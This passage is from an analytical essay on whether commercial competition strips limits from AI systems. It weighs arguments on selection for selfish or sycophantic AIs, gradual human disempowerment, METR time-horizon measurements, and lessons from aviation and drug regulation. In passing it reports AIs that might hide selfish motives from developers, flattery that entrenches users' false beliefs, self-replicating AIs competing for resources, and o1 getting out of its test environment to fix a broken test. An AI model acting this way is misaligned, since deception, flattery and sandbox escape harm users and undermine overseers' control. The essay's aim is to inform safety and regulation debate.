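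Hendrycks can reply that competition leaves developers little choice, because a company that rejects the most effective agent will lose to one that accepts it. An AI that understood what its developers were selecting for might also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair point about evolution, but an AI might acquire selfish motives another way, such as from human text.

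Boudry and Friederich make a good case that market competition needn't breed selfish AIs. But they warn that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, since people have bred some dogs to be aggressive and an army might select AIs for the ability to kill. A company that wants an AI to act without asking permission can select for that, and may get an obedient AI with very few limits. Competition can therefore remove limits even if Hendrycks is wrong that it favors selfish AIs.

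*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also predicts that selection for usefulness will make AIs submissive rather than domineering. It warns that the resulting flattery is dangerous, because an AI that always agrees with its users can make their unrealistic beliefs more extreme. Powerful rulers have the same problem with yes-men, and chatbots extend it to anyone who uses them.

The dispute has continued in the journal PNAS. Boudry recounts in *What Does AI Want?* that three researchers warned there about "Evolvable AI", he wrote a critical commentary, and they replied. Boudry and Friederich agree with the other side that AIs which copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money would be gravely dangerous.

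### When institutions no longer need people

Competition could also weaken the external limits that protect people from governments and companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that these institutions serve human interests partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep many of them reasonably content.

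If AI could do most work better and more cheaply, companies and states would depend less on people. A company that insisted on human oversight would fall behind its competitors, and a state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for AIs. And people who expect AI to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, which makes that outcome more likely.

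In this scenario, people in general could lose influence even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted and none seized power or had bad goals. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies which profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on changing public opinion and policy, and that the laws may then favour further replacement. This makes it harder for voters who notice what is happening to pass laws that protect their position, but it doesn't show that they would fail.

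*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress stalled while companies still needed human workers, those workers would keep some of their bargaining power. There is some evidence that progress is uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

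An economy that needs human judgement might need only a small number of people with unusually good judgement, and everyone else could still lose influence. A pause in progress would only delay this unless people used the time to change the incentives.

### What has happened to actual limits

The best-documented change is in the length of task AI can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it should complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours.

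In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR's original chart showed that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months, or grew eightfold each year. The new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

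The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that size, a 12-hour horizon could really be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

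Ordinary work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. An AI may therefore still need a person's help with jobs much shorter than its headline time horizon suggests.

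Developers have also relaxed the limit on memory. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens at once in 2020, while Google announced a model in 2024 that could take in a million. Trazzi and Yampolskiy had hoped to limit an AI's working memory to two or three items, but customers wanted programs that could read a whole contract or codebase.

Models now also spend longer on hard questions. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, learned to write out long chains of reasoning before it answered, and other developers soon offered similar models. Some products also divide a job among several agents. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its multi-agent research system used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

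Developers have also given models more autonomy, including control of cursors, web browsers and computer systems. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI companies do this because it makes business sense and users want it. It adds that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them take more initiative, and describes how o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

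Most of these limits were never safety measures. GPT-3's memory wasn't kept small to protect the public, so its expansion doesn't prove that developers would drop a limit they had adopted for safety. Many companies still train their models to refuse dangerous requests, although this loses them some customers. But the record is evidence against the hope that AI will stay within human-sized limits by default, because customers would pay to remove nearly every such limit.

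### Limits that save money

Competition doesn't remove every limit. On the resource-rational view, any sensible agent economises on computation. Many recent language models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them cheaper to run. Customers can often choose a lower reasoning effort for a lower price. A developer has no reason to drop limits like these as long as they save more money than they lose.

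Limits set by the cost of computation offer little protection because they are loosest where the stakes are highest. Suppose that $100 of extra computation raises an AI's chance of success by one percentage point. It is worth buying only if success is worth more than $10,000. A company would not pay for it when the AI handles a $40 refund, but would when the AI negotiates a $50 million contract. Somebody using an AI to seize control of a country would presumably buy all the computation available.

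These limits also loosen as computation gets cheaper. If its price halved, the same extra thought would be worth buying for anything above $5,000.

Physical limits will remain whatever developers do, because chips need electricity and cooling, and signals take time to travel between them. But a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. Energy costs may slow the growth of AI and restrict the number of copies, but they don't keep AI at the level of a person.

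### How aircraft and medicines kept their limits

Some industries have kept costly limits for decades despite strong competition. Airlines could save money by making pilots work longer hours, and drug companies could by skipping clinical trials. They don't, mainly because the same rules apply to their competitors.

Aviation had the advantage that everyone can see a crash, investigators can usually find its cause, and passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. Boudry and Friederich attribute the industry's progress to better understanding of physics and engineering and to national and international regulation. They also point to Pan Am, whose security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to expensive legal settlements and contributed to its bankruptcy. In terms of the two-developer example, the company responsible bore a large part of the accident cost.

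Disasters also led to safety rules in medicine. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, Congress also required proof that drugs worked. Patients usually can't judge a drug's safety for themselves, so medicine relied more on regulators and less on customers than aviation did.

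According to Boudry and Friederich, nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated, and some analysts now think its safety rules are excessive. Some critics had predicted that competition would instead erode its safety. A strict regulator can resist commercial pressure, though it may do so by making the technology expensive and rare.

| What helped | Aviation | Medicine | AI in late 2026 |
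|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that people could see and trace | Crashes and investigations | Poisonings and birth defects | For some accidents, but much less for slow or hidden harms |
| A regulator that could stop a product | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| A shared standard of safety | Aircraft certification | Clinical trials | Many tests of ability, but no agreed test of safe goals |

The AI industry could acquire some of what is missing. Amodei's proposals show that at least one leading developer wants legislation. Rivals can also cooperate when a danger is concrete. Mowshowitz reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and two other companies jointly urged a rapid move to stronger encryption after recent advances in code-breaking. But these companies were mostly asking people to improve their defences, and agreeing to limit their own products is harder.

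Boudry and Friederich name two further differences that make AI harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors. An aircraft or a reactor can fail in a fairly small number of ways that engineers understand, whereas a general-purpose AI could do harm in too many ways to list in advance. Engineers also know how a reactor works but often can't explain why an AI did something. For example, an inspector can check whether a company still requires human approval but can't yet reliably check whether an AI has safe goals.

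Aviation and medicine also became safer by learning from their failures. Investigators could study a crash and change the rules while most aircraft kept flying safely. AI developers can learn from small accidents this way if they can establish which missing limit caused each one. They could not learn this way after a disaster that left people unable to switch the system off.
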